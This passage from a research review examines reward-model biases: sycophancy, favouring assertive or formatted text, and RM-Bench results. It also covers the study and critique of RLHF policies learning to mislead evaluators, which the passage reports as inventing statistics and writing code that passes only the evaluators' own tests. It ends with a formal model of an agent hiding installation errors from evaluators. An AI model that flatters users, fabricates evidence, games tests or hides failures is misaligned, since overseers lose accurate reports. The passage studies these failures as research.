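Fein and colleagues then tried the remedy that had worked for hedging, this time removing the direction that separates agreeing with the user's suggestion from contradicting it. The table shows the results on BigBench. Harm is the share of questions originally answered correctly on which a wrong hint led to the hinted answer, and help is the share of questions originally answered incorrectly on which a right hint led to the right answer.

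| Reward model | Harm, before → after | Help, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork (Llama 8B) | 30.5% → 17.7% | 35.9% → 16.0% |
| Skywork (Qwen 8B) | 36.5% → 16.0% | 57.0% → 16.8% |
| Skywork (Qwen 0.6B) | 54.5% → 30.2% | 65.9% → 26.2% |
| Allen (Llama 8B) | 55.4% → 52.4% | 78.0% → 19.6% |
| DeBERTa | 68.7% → 64.6% | 41.2% → 34.2% |

The harm rate fell for every model, but the help rate fell more. Results on other datasets were often worse. On GSM8K, for example, the Allen model's harm rate rose from 75.6% to 88.7% while its help rate fell from 96.3% to 27.6%.

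This trade-off is hard to avoid. Suppose agreeing with the user adds 1.0 to a response's score. On one question, the right answer leads by 0.6 without a hint, so a wrong hint puts the wrong answer ahead by 0.4. On another, the right answer trails by 0.6, so a right hint puts it ahead by 0.4. Cutting the bonus to 0.5 prevents the error on the first question but loses the improvement on the second. The direction represents agreement, not whether the user is right, so removing it lowers the reward for agreeing with a user who is right as well as one who is wrong.

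The correction removed three quarters of the Allen model's help on BigBench but almost none of its harm. Losing the help might be acceptable if the aim were a reward model that ignores hints altogether, but such a model would have a harm rate of zero as well as a help rate of zero. The correction must therefore have removed something besides a bonus for agreement. Fein and colleagues attribute this to an overlap, inside these models, between agreement with the user and useful signals. That would make sense if users in the training data were usually right, since agreement would then be decent evidence of correctness.

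### When deference is reasonable

A user's opinion is evidence, and Bayes' rule determines how much it should change a judgement. If a scorer is 80% confident in the first of two possible answers, and a user who is right 70% of the time chooses the second, the scorer's confidence should fall to 63%, and it should still rank the first answer higher. If the user is right 90% of the time, the scorer's confidence should fall to 31%, and it should defer to the user. *BASIL* (2025) applies this standard to language models. It measures how far a user's opinion shifts a model's estimate and, separately, whether the shift makes the estimate more or less consistent with Bayes' rule.

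The rates from Fein and colleagues allow a rough calculation of how reliable users would have to be for hints to pay off. Let $a$ be the share of questions that a reward model gets right without a hint, and $u$ the share of hints that are right. For the larger Qwen-based model, using its MMLU rates and the 4.1% of right answers it abandoned after a correct hint (across all question sets), hints raise accuracy if

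$$0.452\,(1-a)\,u \;>\; a\,\big[0.219\,(1-u)+0.041\,u\big]$$

The left side is the gain on questions the model had wrong, and the right side is the loss on questions it had right. If the model alone gets 70% of questions right, users need to be correct about 59% of the time, and if it gets 90% right, about 96% of the time. This assumes that users are equally reliable on both kinds of question. That is generous to users, since questions that are hard for the model are probably often hard for people too.

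On exam questions, the user's view should have little effect on an accurate reward model's scores. It should count for much more when users describe their own symptoms, preferences or workplace, because they have information that the reward model lacks. Multiple-choice tests don't include these cases.

Some of the apparent deference may also have little to do with the user. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that language models also shift towards wrong answers attributed to other sources, and more so when the prompt presents the source as reliable. When the user and an outside source backed different wrong answers, the models gave the outside source's answer more often. If reward models behave similarly, part of what Fein and colleagues measured is a general tendency to accept whatever the prompt asserts. Attributing the same hints to a third party would test this.

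### From scores to trained behaviour

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, connect these scores to what a policy learns. They took factual questions on which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the assistant's first one, and generated 64 responses that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. (This includes prompts on which a reward model would have favoured the wrong answer anyway, so it isn't a pure measure of deference.)

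Let $p$ be the policy's initial probability of agreeing with the mistaken user, and $\Delta$ the average score of agreeing responses minus that of correcting ones. With $\beta$ as the price of drifting from the starting policy, as in the training objective given earlier, weak optimisation changes the probability of agreement by approximately

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,p\,(1-p)\,\Delta$$

With $p=0.3$, $\Delta=0.5$ and $\beta=2$, agreement rises from 30% to about 35%. If the policy almost never agrees with the mistake initially, $p(1-p)$ is close to zero and the reward model's bias has little effect. Under strong optimisation, the average gap no longer reliably predicts the change in agreement, because a few agreeing responses with extremely high scores can outweigh it. The 4,096-sample selection by Sharma and colleagues produced such responses.

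Under best-of-N, agreement with the mistaken user rose with N on prompts where the gap $\Delta$ was positive and fell where it was negative. This may help explain why Sharma and colleagues got mixed results from the Claude 2 reward model. Best-of-N with up to 32 samples reduced two forms of sycophancy, including adopting a user's wrong answer, while reinforcement learning increased two forms, including giving more positive feedback on arguments the user liked. Those arguments were generated with instructions to include a serious logical error in each, so some of the extra praise went to bad reasoning.

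Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction that subtracts a penalty for agreement only when the user is wrong. It changes the trained policy as little as possible while stopping training from increasing agreement with false claims. Unlike the projection, it leaves the reward for agreeing with correct users intact. But a developer has to know which users are wrong and needs a reliable detector of agreement that the policy cannot exploit. They prove the result but do not test it in training.

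They conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, because a user with a false belief will tend to prefer the response that shares it. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) partly test this in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They used a language model to grade how far responses in three preference datasets agreed with the user, and whether the user's claim was valid. They then took the share of pairs in which the preferred response agreed more with the user than the other response did, and subtracted the share in which it agreed less. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the difference was 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, where users judge responses to their own prompts. It was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, where crowd-workers choose as if they had written the requests, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment,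 which samples annotators from five countries.

That fits the conjecture, but the datasets differ in more than who does the judging, and across all claims the difference was slightly larger in HH-RLHF (10.6 points) than in Chatbot Arena (8.6). Many of the positive differences come from valid claims, including 14.5 points for valid factual claims in HH-RLHF. Labellers who rightly prefer agreement with valid claims can teach a reward model that agreement is good in general, even if none of them wants to flatter a user who is wrong.

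## Tracing biases to annotators and preference data

Annotators' preferences for assertive wording, lists and length can reach a reward model much as a preference for agreement can. Researchers have studied these features in annotators' judgements, in the datasets that record those judgements, and in the reward models trained on those datasets.

### Annotators miss more errors in assertive text

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. The models received hidden instructions to sound authoritative and persuasive, to sound cautious and unsure, to use technical language, or to use simple words. One group of crowd-workers, instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, marked the errors in each response. A second group rated each response's overall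 quality from 1 to 5, and a third rated how assertive and complex it was.

Changing a response's tone may also change how many errors it contains. The researchers checked 300 of the responses themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table shows the share of responses that each group marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Instruction to the model | Crowd-workers | Researchers |
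|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |

The crowd-workers marked errors about three times as often in cautious responses as in assertive ones, although the researchers found errors in only half as many cautious responses as assertive ones. Even if every mark was correct, the workers caught at most 57% of the faulty cautious responses and 9% of the faulty assertive ones. Complexity made little difference to the crowd-workers' error rates.

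These percentages come from checking only roughly 60 responses per instruction, so the gap between 20.3% and 24.6% is two or three responses. The cautious responses were also shorter, which left fewer claims to check. Still, the contrast between assertive and cautious text is large, and the two groups' error rates moved in opposite directions.

This could plausibly lead reward models to score sound and unsound reasoning differently, because a confident tone can hide errors only in responses that contain them. Suppose an annotator deducts 1 point for each faulty response they catch. At the detection rates above, a faulty response loses an average of 0.57 points in a cautious tone and 0.09 in an assertive one, so the assertive tone raises its average score by 0.48 points. A correct response gains nothing in this way. The invented table at the start shows the same pattern, with confidence helping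 the unsound argument most.

The effect on preference labels could be much smaller, though. In a related experiment by Hosking and colleagues, refusals lowered the overall quality rating most, while factual errors and misreadings of the request lowered it much less. If annotators barely penalise the errors they notice, hiding an error does little to raise the rating. Quality ratings did correlate with assertiveness (0.68) and complexity (0.53), but better responses may simply sound more assertive. Hosking and colleagues don't report whether an assertive tone benefits accurate and inaccurate responses equally, which would settle the matter.

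### How a preference becomes a weight

Suppose two responses are equally good and differ only in that one uses a list, and labellers choose the list 60% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives the list a weight of

$$w=\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4}\approx 0.41$$

This calculation does not include soundness. If labellers choose the list 60% of the time both when the two responses are sound and when both are unsound, the list adds 0.41 to the score in either case.

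This equal bonus is most likely to reverse a ranking when errors are hard to see. If labellers prefer a sound response to an obviously flawed one 80% of the time, the sound response scores 1.39 higher. Adding a list to the flawed response cuts that lead to 0.98. If the error is subtle and labellers prefer the sound response only 55% of the time, its lead is 0.20, and the same list puts the flawed response ahead by 0.20.

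Ranking by score also turns a mild preference into an absolute one. Labellers chose the list in 60% of these pairs, but a reward model that learned the weight perfectly would score the list higher in *every* otherwise equal pair, because the weight of 0.41 is positive. A reward model can therefore favour a feature far more often than its labellers did without overestimating the feature's weight.

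A reward model may not learn the annotators' asymmetry. Suppose assertive responses win 70% of comparisons between two wrong answers and 55% of comparisons between two right ones. The appropriate weights on assertiveness, in log-odds, are 0.85 and 0.20. But a reward model that can't distinguish right from wrong answers has to use one weight for both. With equal numbers of both kinds of pair, assertive responses win 62.5% overall, and the weight is 0.51. So a reward model needs some ability to detect errors before it can learn to give assertiveness more weight in wrong answers.

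### Five features in one dataset

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied length, list-like structure, jargon, agreeable wording and vagueness. They tested four existing reward models trained on the same public Skywork dataset of preference pairs, an earlier version of the data used to train the Skywork models described above.

To isolate a feature, one could have a language model add it to a response and compare the scores before and after. But rewriting changes other things too, such as how smoothly the text reads. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o rewrite each response twice, first to add the feature and then to remove it again. They compared the two rewritten versions, so side effects common to both rewrites should roughly cancel. This gave 100 pairs per feature. Three people judged each pair, and the majority verdict served as the standard.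 (For vagueness, which needed technical knowledge, the researchers were the judges.)

The reward models scored the structured response higher in 89.5% of pairs and the longer one higher in 60.1%. Their scores conflicted with the human majority's preference in an average of 39.4% of cases across the five features.

However, human judges preferred structured responses about as often as the reward models did, so the 89.5% isn't evidence of a mismatch with people. The reward models and the human majority disagreed on only 12.6% of these pairs. Length is a clearer case of mismatch, since people chose the longer response in only 33.7% of pairs. People chose the version with jargon 20.9% of the time and the reward models chose it 47.5% of the time, so the reward models were close to neutral about jargon, while people disliked it. Two judges choosing independently at those rates would disagree on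 49% of pairs. The actual figure was slightly over 50%, so the reward models' choices gave essentially no information about which uses of jargon people minded.

Some disagreement is unavoidable because people's judgments differ. Agreement among the three judges ranged from 72% for length to 86% for vagueness, with a two-to-one split counted as two-thirds agreement.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source of these biases in a sample of 2,500 training pairs. Labellers had chosen the structured response in 65.5% of the pairs where only one was structured, and the response with jargon in 54.4% of the pairs where only one contained it. If the responses were otherwise equal, these shares would imply weights of 0.64 for structure and 0.18 for jargon.

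The imbalance is a plausible cause of the preference for structure, but it explains the results for jargon less well. Even a weight of 0.18 should make responses with jargon win nearly every otherwise equal pair, but those responses won fewer than half. In natural data, jargon probably comes with other qualities, such as expertise or detail, and the reward models may have learned to reward those instead. Similarly, if stronger language models write more lists, some of the 65.5% for structure reflects better content.

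The researchers also measured how the presence of each feature in the rewritten pairs correlated with the choices of people and of reward models. The average correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models. People's choices are noisier than fixed scores, which should bring their correlations closer to zero but wouldn't reverse the sign. For length, vagueness and agreeable wording, the correlation with human choices was about the same in the training sample as in the rewritten pairs. A simple imbalance in the labels therefore can't easily explain why the reward models favoured these features more than people did.

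Agreeable wording was an exception to the general pattern, because the reward models favoured it slightly less often than people did. The LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) favoured it in roughly 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. A developer who replaces human labellers with such judges could therefore introduce a preference for agreement. This comparison differs from Sharma and colleagues' measurement of human choices, because the edits here were meant to change the wording but not the content.

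### Adding examples in which the feature loses

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* adds training pairs in which only the rejected response has the feature, to break the link between the feature and being preferred. The researchers take an original pair in which neither response has the feature and use GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response, leaving the chosen response unchanged. They then train each reward model further on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, in some cases with a few hundred ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena.

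Suppose the response with jargon wins in 600 of 1,000 otherwise equal pairs. Adding 200 pairs in which it loses brings its record to 600 out of 1,200 and reduces the reward model's weight on jargon to zero. Adding 500 instead brings the record to 600 out of 1,500 and the weight to −0.41, a bias as large as the original but in the opposite direction. Real additions have less effect per pair, because the rejected response's lower quality explains part of the loss, but a developer still has to choose how many to add.

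The average conflict with human majorities fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The gap between how often people and reward models chose the version with the feature halved, from 20.5 to 10.0 points. The improvement was uneven, as the changes for each feature show (in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals for the second column):

| Feature | Change in how often the model favours it | Change in conflict with people |
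|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to +11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to +14.9) |
| Agreeable wording | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to +18.7) |

Agreement with people clearly improved only for vagueness and jargon. The reward models had not favoured structure or agreeable wording more than people did, so there was little to correct by pushing them away from those features.

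Average scores on RewardBench barely changed, but this is limited reassurance because RewardBench has format cues of its own. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) notes that in RewardBench's maths pairs, the preferred answer often appears in a box, while the rejected one follows a plain "Answer" heading. A reward model can score well on such pairs without checking the maths.

The new examples also always put the feature on the worse response, so the reward model might learn that jargon is bad everywhere or only in weak responses, which would be an interaction with quality. Testing the retrained models separately on strong and weak responses would show which, but Bharadwaj and colleagues did not split their results this way.

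### Planting a preference for bold text

The causes of a bias are hard to separate in natural datasets, so Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, introduced a bias deliberately. They started from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rates responses, and kept the 71,600 pairs with clearly different ratings. For a clean baseline, they deleted every example containing the format under study. They then added a few pairs of almost identical responses, always marking the formatted version as preferred, and trained a reward model based on Llama 3 8B. They tested it on 200 pairs for each format, where an unbiased reward model would favour the formatted version about half the time.

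| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Bold text favoured | List favoured |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

Adding at most about 500 pairs was enough to produce a strong preference for bold text. This is good evidence that preference data can cause a format bias, since the added pairs are the only intended difference between the training sets.

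The small percentage is somewhat misleading, however, because after the deletions the added pairs were the only direct evidence about the format, and all of them favored it. In ordinary data, other examples would dilute their effect. If 7,000 existing pairs differed in bold text and split evenly, adding 500 would raise bold text's share of wins to 53% and its weight to only 0.13. That weight could still decide near-ties, but it would rarely outweigh a visible difference in quality.

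The baseline model also favoured bold text in 57.5% of pairs, although none of its training examples contained any. This is a modest departure from 50% with 200 test pairs, but some of the preference may have come from the underlying language model. Cleaning the preference data would not remove a bias from that source.

Correcting some of a reward model's biases can also leave others in place or make them worse. Zhang and colleagues compared a public reward model with a version that other researchers had trained further to counter several known biases. The preference for bold text fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, but the preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

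How developers collect labels also seems to affect these biases. In comparisons from AlpacaEval, a benchmark where GPT-4 gives one overall verdict, 42.8% of preferred responses and 16.8% of the others used bold text. In UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 first rates truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction-following, the shares were 3.2% and 2.6%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that rating these qualities separately makes format less influential, although the responses came from different language models, which could also explain some of the difference. Hosking and colleagues found a related effect in people. Annotators who had just checked a response for errors gave overall ratings that tracked those errors more closely than other annotators' ratings did. A checklist may therefore lead annotators to give more weight to errors, at least to those they can find.

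### Crossing correctness with style

Bharadwaj's and Zhang's experiments vary only style and don't include matched right and wrong answers, so they can't show whether style helps wrong answers more than right ones. Hosking and colleagues estimated how many errors each tone produced, but they did not control which responses contained errors. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) varies both correctness and style.

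Their benchmark has about 1,300 prompts covering chat, maths, code and safety. GPT-4o wrote both the right and the wrong answer to most prompts, so a reward model can't identify the right one by recognising a stronger model's writing. For chat, the researchers had GPT-4o insert a factual error, such as replacing superposition with quantum entanglement as the idea Schrödinger's cat illustrates, and people checked the results. For maths and code, they sampled several answers and picked one that passed an automatic check and one that failed. The safety prompts test whether a reward model favours refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, which has little to do with sound reasoning.

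Each answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. Pairing every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. "Normal" accuracy is measured on the three pairs in which both answers share a style, "Easy" on the three in which the right answer has the more elaborate style, and "Hard" on the three in which the wrong answer does. In the Schrödinger example, one reward model gave the correct sentence 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47, but it gave a longer version of the wrong sentence 4.66.

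Skywork's first reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B was the top model on the benchmark in 2024. On maths it scored 87.6% on Easy, 65.9% on Normal and 28.4% on Hard. It could detect some errors when both answers had the same style, but it usually scored the wrong answer higher when that answer looked more elaborate.

These three figures can't show whether style helps wrong answers more than right ones. In the invented scores from the start of the discussion, a confident tone raised the sound argument's score from 2.0 to 2.2 and the unsound one's from 1.0 to 2.1. The sound argument leads by 1.2 when only it is confident, trails by 0.1 when only the unsound one is, and leads by an average of 0.55 when both share a tone. All three figures would be the same if the sound argument always led by 0.55 in a shared tone and confidence raised either argument's score by the same 0.65.

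The difference appears only when each shared style is examined separately. With the unequal bonus, the sound argument leads by 1.0 when both are plain and by 0.1 when both are confident. With the equal bonus, it leads by 0.55 in both styles. RM-Bench contains the scores needed for this test, but model comparisons usually report only the three averages. The separate figures would still need careful interpretation, because GPT-4o produced the concise answers by summarising longer ones, and a summary can leave out the step that contains the error.

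The benchmark is more informative about where a style bias comes from. Liu and colleagues tested four reward models of the same size and family, each trained on 60,000 pairs from a different preference dataset:

| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 69.2% | 61.4% | 49.7% |
| Nectar | 61.5% | 55.5% | 45.4% |
| Stack Exchange | 86.7% | 60.3% | 23.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | 87.0% | 54.2% | 15.5% |

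The gap between Easy and Hard was 71.5 points for the model trained on Chatbot Arena votes and 19.5 for the one trained on HH-RLHF. When the answers had the same style, the Chatbot Arena model was barely better than guessing, so it had learned a lot about style and little about correctness. These differences probably come from the data, though the datasets differ in their topics and answers as well as in who labelled them.

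### Current scores on RM-Bench

Newer reward models do much better. The table shows overall results from Liu and colleagues, *Open Rubric System* (2026) and *Patterning in Practice* (2026) for Skywork's first Llama-based model and three models from its second series.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First series (Llama 8B) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
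| Second series (Qwen 0.6B) | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% | 74.4% |
| Second series (Qwen 8B) | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% | 82.6% |
| Second series (Llama 8B) | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% | 92.8% |

Generative reward models have reached similar scores. *Skill-RM* (2026), which gives a language model a structured evaluation procedure, reports an average of 91.5% with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model and 84.2% with a larger one.

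Both Llama-based Skywork models build on Llama 3.1 8B, so the improvement must come largely from Skywork's data and training. The gap between Easy and Hard accuracy fell from 42.4 points to 10.5. Much of that drop reflects better error detection, because a style bonus reverses fewer rankings when the right answer has a bigger lead. In log odds, which avoid some of the compression near 100%, the gap fell by only about a quarter, from 2.2 to 1.6, while Normal accuracy rose from 1.1 to 2.9. This calculation is rough because accuracy pools prompts of different difficulty, but it suggests that much of the style bonus may remain. Fein and colleagues found that the newer Llama-based model penalises hedges in nearly every case, and RM-Bench doesn't vary hedging.

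*Patterning in Practice* shows the opposite kind of change. It trained a Gemma 2 9B reward model on the Skywork data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, then tested a method for reducing the model's biases. Hard accuracy rose from 42.4% to 52.6%, Easy accuracy fell from 87.6% to 82.0%, and Normal accuracy barely changed, from 70.6% to 71.2%. The model relied less on style but was little better at telling right answers from wrong ones in the same style.

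## Arguments scored without the evidence needed to check them

A reward model can miss an error because the argument's style hides it, or because the input lacks the information needed to find it. For example, if an argument quotes a sentence from a short story, a reward model that receives the argument without the story can't tell whether the quotation is real. It will give two equally polished arguments about the same score, even if the quotation in one of them is invented.

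A reward model without the evidence needed to check an argument can learn at most how often arguments of that kind have turned out to be right. It therefore scores sound and unsound arguments of the same kind alike. Training can still favour the unsound ones, because a fabricated argument can include whatever scores best and isn't limited to the evidence that exists, as an honest argument is.

### More convincing, but no more accurate

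*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF can make a policy more convincing without making it more accurate. In one task, based on the QuALITY dataset, a policy answered questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens. For each question, it had to choose between the correct answer and the most popular wrong one, and argue for its choice. In the other task, APPS, a policy wrote Python programs, which counted as correct if they passed every test for the problem (34 on average).

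Wen and colleagues trained the reading policy, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, in two runs. One run used a task-specific reward model trained on people's verdicts on earlier arguments about QuALITY questions, and the other used a general reward model trained on votes in Chatbot Arena. The programming policy had no reward model. It received a reward of 1 if its program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise, because people in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of only 2.4 simple tests. These rewards correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as people's verdicts correlated with each other's (0.63).

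People then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. For the reading task, 35 freelancers had three minutes per argument and could read the passage. For the programming task, 10 students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. An output counted as approved if the evaluator was more than 50% confident it was correct.

| Training reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
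|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time on two-option questions, which is worse than guessing. The false positive rates cover only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so they compare wrong outputs on the same questions.

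The table also shows roughly where the extra approval went. Let $c$ be the share of outputs that are correct, which stays about constant, and let $a_R$ and $a_W$ be the approval rates for right and wrong outputs. Approval is $c\,a_R+(1-c)\,a_W$ and the error rate is $c\,(1-a_R)+(1-c)\,a_W$. Adding and subtracting the changes in these two quantities gives

$$\Delta\text{approval}+\Delta\text{error}=2(1-c)\,\Delta a_W,\qquad \Delta\text{approval}-\Delta\text{error}=2c\,\Delta a_R$$

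About half the answers in the reading task were correct, which implies that approval of wrong answers rose by about 22 points with the task-specific reward model and 17 with the general one. Approval of right answers fell by about 10 points with the task-specific model and rose by about 2 with the general one. In the programming task, approval of right programs hardly changed, whatever the value of $c$. Almost all the extra approval went to wrong outputs. However, this asymmetry is in people's verdicts, and the experiment does not compare the reward models' own scores for right and wrong arguments.

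Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the result. Evaluators used the full three minutes on arguments from both versions of the policy, and they spent slightly longer on the trained version's programs than on the earlier version's (558 seconds against 540). The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup. When Wen and colleagues trained policies on true correctness instead of the imperfect rewards, correctness improved and the policies misled people far less often when they were wrong, so reinforcement learning itself was not the problem.

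The trained policies' outputs suggest how they misled people. In one case, the reading policy invented economic statistics to support a wrong answer about open-access journals, and the evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing. The arguments had also become more consistent. Before training, the policy sometimes began by defending one option and ended up defending the other, which made the error easy to spot. A consistent argument from invented facts is still unsound, but a reader has to check the facts to find that out.

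The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. One passed only 26.8% of the official tests but all of the tests its evaluator wrote. The untrained policy's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its clearer structure made the mistake easy to find.

### What the policy and the reward model could read

Three other researchers later set out to build on this experiment and found two serious problems in its code. In the reading task, both reward models received the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but not the story. The general reward model therefore could not check an answer against the text, however capable the model was. The task-specific reward model was also trained without the story, so it could only learn which arguments tended to persuade people or accompany right answers.

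The second problem was that the policy saw very little of the story either. The code cut each passage after 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. The critics asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened texts, and it judged that the shortened version lacked the information needed to answer the question in 88.6% of training examples and 86.4% of validation examples. (GPT-4o answered 95% and 92% of the questions correctly from the full text, so its judgements are probably good but not exact.)

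A policy that can reliably answer 12% of two-option questions and picks at random on the rest will be right about 56% of the time. It is therefore much less surprising than it first appears that correctness didn't improve. In the critics' reruns of the original setup, the policy gave the same letter, A or B, for about 98% of its answers. Some improvement must still have been possible, since training on true correctness raised accuracy, perhaps because the wording of the options contains hints.

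The critics then retrained the policy with the general reward model, this time giving both models the full stories. Llama 2 can read only 4,096 tokens, so they replaced it with Llama 3.1 8B. They also changed the prompts so that the policy reasoned before answering instead of choosing an answer and then defending it. In a further run, they kept the new model and prompts but withheld the full stories again.

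| Setup | Access to the story | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model and prompts | Policy: opening only; reward model: none | About 50% |
| New model and prompts | Policy: opening only; reward model: none | Close to 50% |
| New model and prompts | Full story for both | Just over 70% |

The second and third rows differ only in access to the story, so the full text accounts for most of the gain in accuracy. In the original setup, accuracy fell slightly while the reward rose, which is how the critics define reward hacking. That decline was already absent in the second row, so the new model or the new prompts, rather than the full text, must have removed it.

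This definition of reward hacking is rather narrow, because the policy may still be learning to persuade if accuracy stays at 50% while the score rises. Wen and colleagues reported that pattern in people's verdicts. The new prompts also mention a check that marks whether each quotation matches the story. If those marks remained when the critics withheld the stories, the reward model could still penalise invented quotations, so the second row would not show how it scores arguments with no information about the story.

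The critics' rerun shows that a policy can become much more accurate when both it and its reward model have the text. But the critics didn't repeat the human study, so the rerun can't show how often people would accept the remaining wrong answers. They also reran only one of the three setups, partly because each run took eight large GPUs about three days.

The programming task has milder problems. The experiment's code cut off about 35% of the prompts, so the policy sometimes lacked part of the problem description or its tests. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. The critics suspect that this contributed to the result but would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of it.

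The original authors replied that they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. They said truncation is common in reinforcement learning software and among companies with limited computing power. They also pointed out that they had neither instructed the policy to deceive nor trained it on examples of deception, and they stood by their description of the effect as unintended.

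The first part of this reply is a good reason to use a reward model that checks the story badly, but a weaker reason to use one that never receives the story. The human evaluators had the passage for three minutes. In earlier experiments, judges who lacked the text had some help, such as a debate between opposing arguments or a tool for verifying quotations. Llama 2's input limit doesn't explain why the text was cut so much, because the model accepts more than eight times as much text as the policy received.

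Nobody disputes that people approved more of the wrong answers after training, but the critique refutes the claim that a standard RLHF pipeline produced this effect in the reading task. Developers normally try to give a policy and its reward model the document that a question is about. The reading task is better seen as an experiment on missing evidence. The policy had little chance of becoming more accurate, and the reward models could not penalise invented facts, so persuasion was the main way left to earn a higher score.

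The programming result is more robust to the critique, but it rests on only 10 evaluators and has a p-value of 0.049. Evidence was missing there too, because a program that passed the two easiest tests earned the full reward even if it would have failed the others.

Neither team gave the full story to the policy while withholding it from the reward model. That experiment would be the most informative here, because the policy could answer correctly if training rewarded it for doing so, and any drift towards inventing evidence would come only from the reward model's lack of access to the story.

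### Evaluators who see part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this kind of ignorance mathematically. In their model, an evaluator knows what counts as a good outcome and reasons sensibly, but sees only part of what happened. Let $s$ stand for everything that happened, $G(s)$ for its true value and $O(s)$ for what the evaluator observes. The evaluator forms a belief $B(s'\mid O(s))$ about what could have produced that observation, and judges by the average value under that belief:

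$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'}B\big(s'\mid O(s)\big)\,G(s')$$

If evaluators choose between pairs according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with $G_{\text{obs}}$ (how good a response looks) in place of the true value, then a reward model trained on enough comparisons learns $G_{\text{obs}}$, up to a constant.

Lang and colleagues illustrate this with an AI agent that installs software and can redirect error messages so that the user never sees them. An empty log could mean that the agent left the system alone or that it hid a failure. The values below are invented and assume that an evaluator who sees an empty log assigns a 20% chance to a hidden failure.

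| What happened | What the evaluator sees | True value | Inferred value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation worked | Success message | 4 | 4 |
| Agent did nothing | Empty log | 0 | −1.2 |
| Installation failed, error shown | Error message | −5 | −5 |
| Installation failed, error hidden | Empty log | −6 | −1.2 |

Hiding the error lowers the true value by 1, because the user doesn't know that anything needs fixing. But it raises the inferred value by 3.8, so evaluators would prefer the hidden failure to the visible one in 98% of comparisons. If installation works 80% of the time, an agent that shows its errors has an average true value and an average inferred value of 2.2. An agent that hides them has an average true value of 2.0 but an average inferred value of 2.96, so training favours the agent that hides its errors.

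With these values, the agent benefits from hiding errors unless the evaluator thinks an empty log is more than 83% likely to mean a hidden failure. An evaluator this suspicious would remove the incentive, but would be unfair to an agent that had left the system alone.

Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. The trained policy looks better than the truly best policy, and evaluators overestimate it more. The definition doesn't require any intent to deceive.

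They also describe a second failure, *overjustification*, in which a policy gives up some real value to make its good work visible. Suppose a quiet installation is worth 4, but the evaluator values it at only 2 because the log is empty. An installation with a long, cluttered log is worth 3 because the log annoys the user, and the evaluator values it at 3 because the log shows that it worked. Training favours the cluttered log, although the quiet installation is better. In written arguments, a similar pressure might produce pages of unnecessary working, since it makes a right answer easier to believe.

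The central theorem says that at least one of these failures must occur whenever the policy that looks best isn't truly best. The reasoning is short. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average true value of a policy $\pi$, and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ its average inferred value. Let $\bar E^{+}$ be the average amount by which evaluators overestimate its outcomes, counting zero when they don't, and let $\bar E^{-}$ be the same for underestimates. Then

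$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)-J(\pi)=\bar E^{+}(\pi)-\bar E^{-}(\pi)$$

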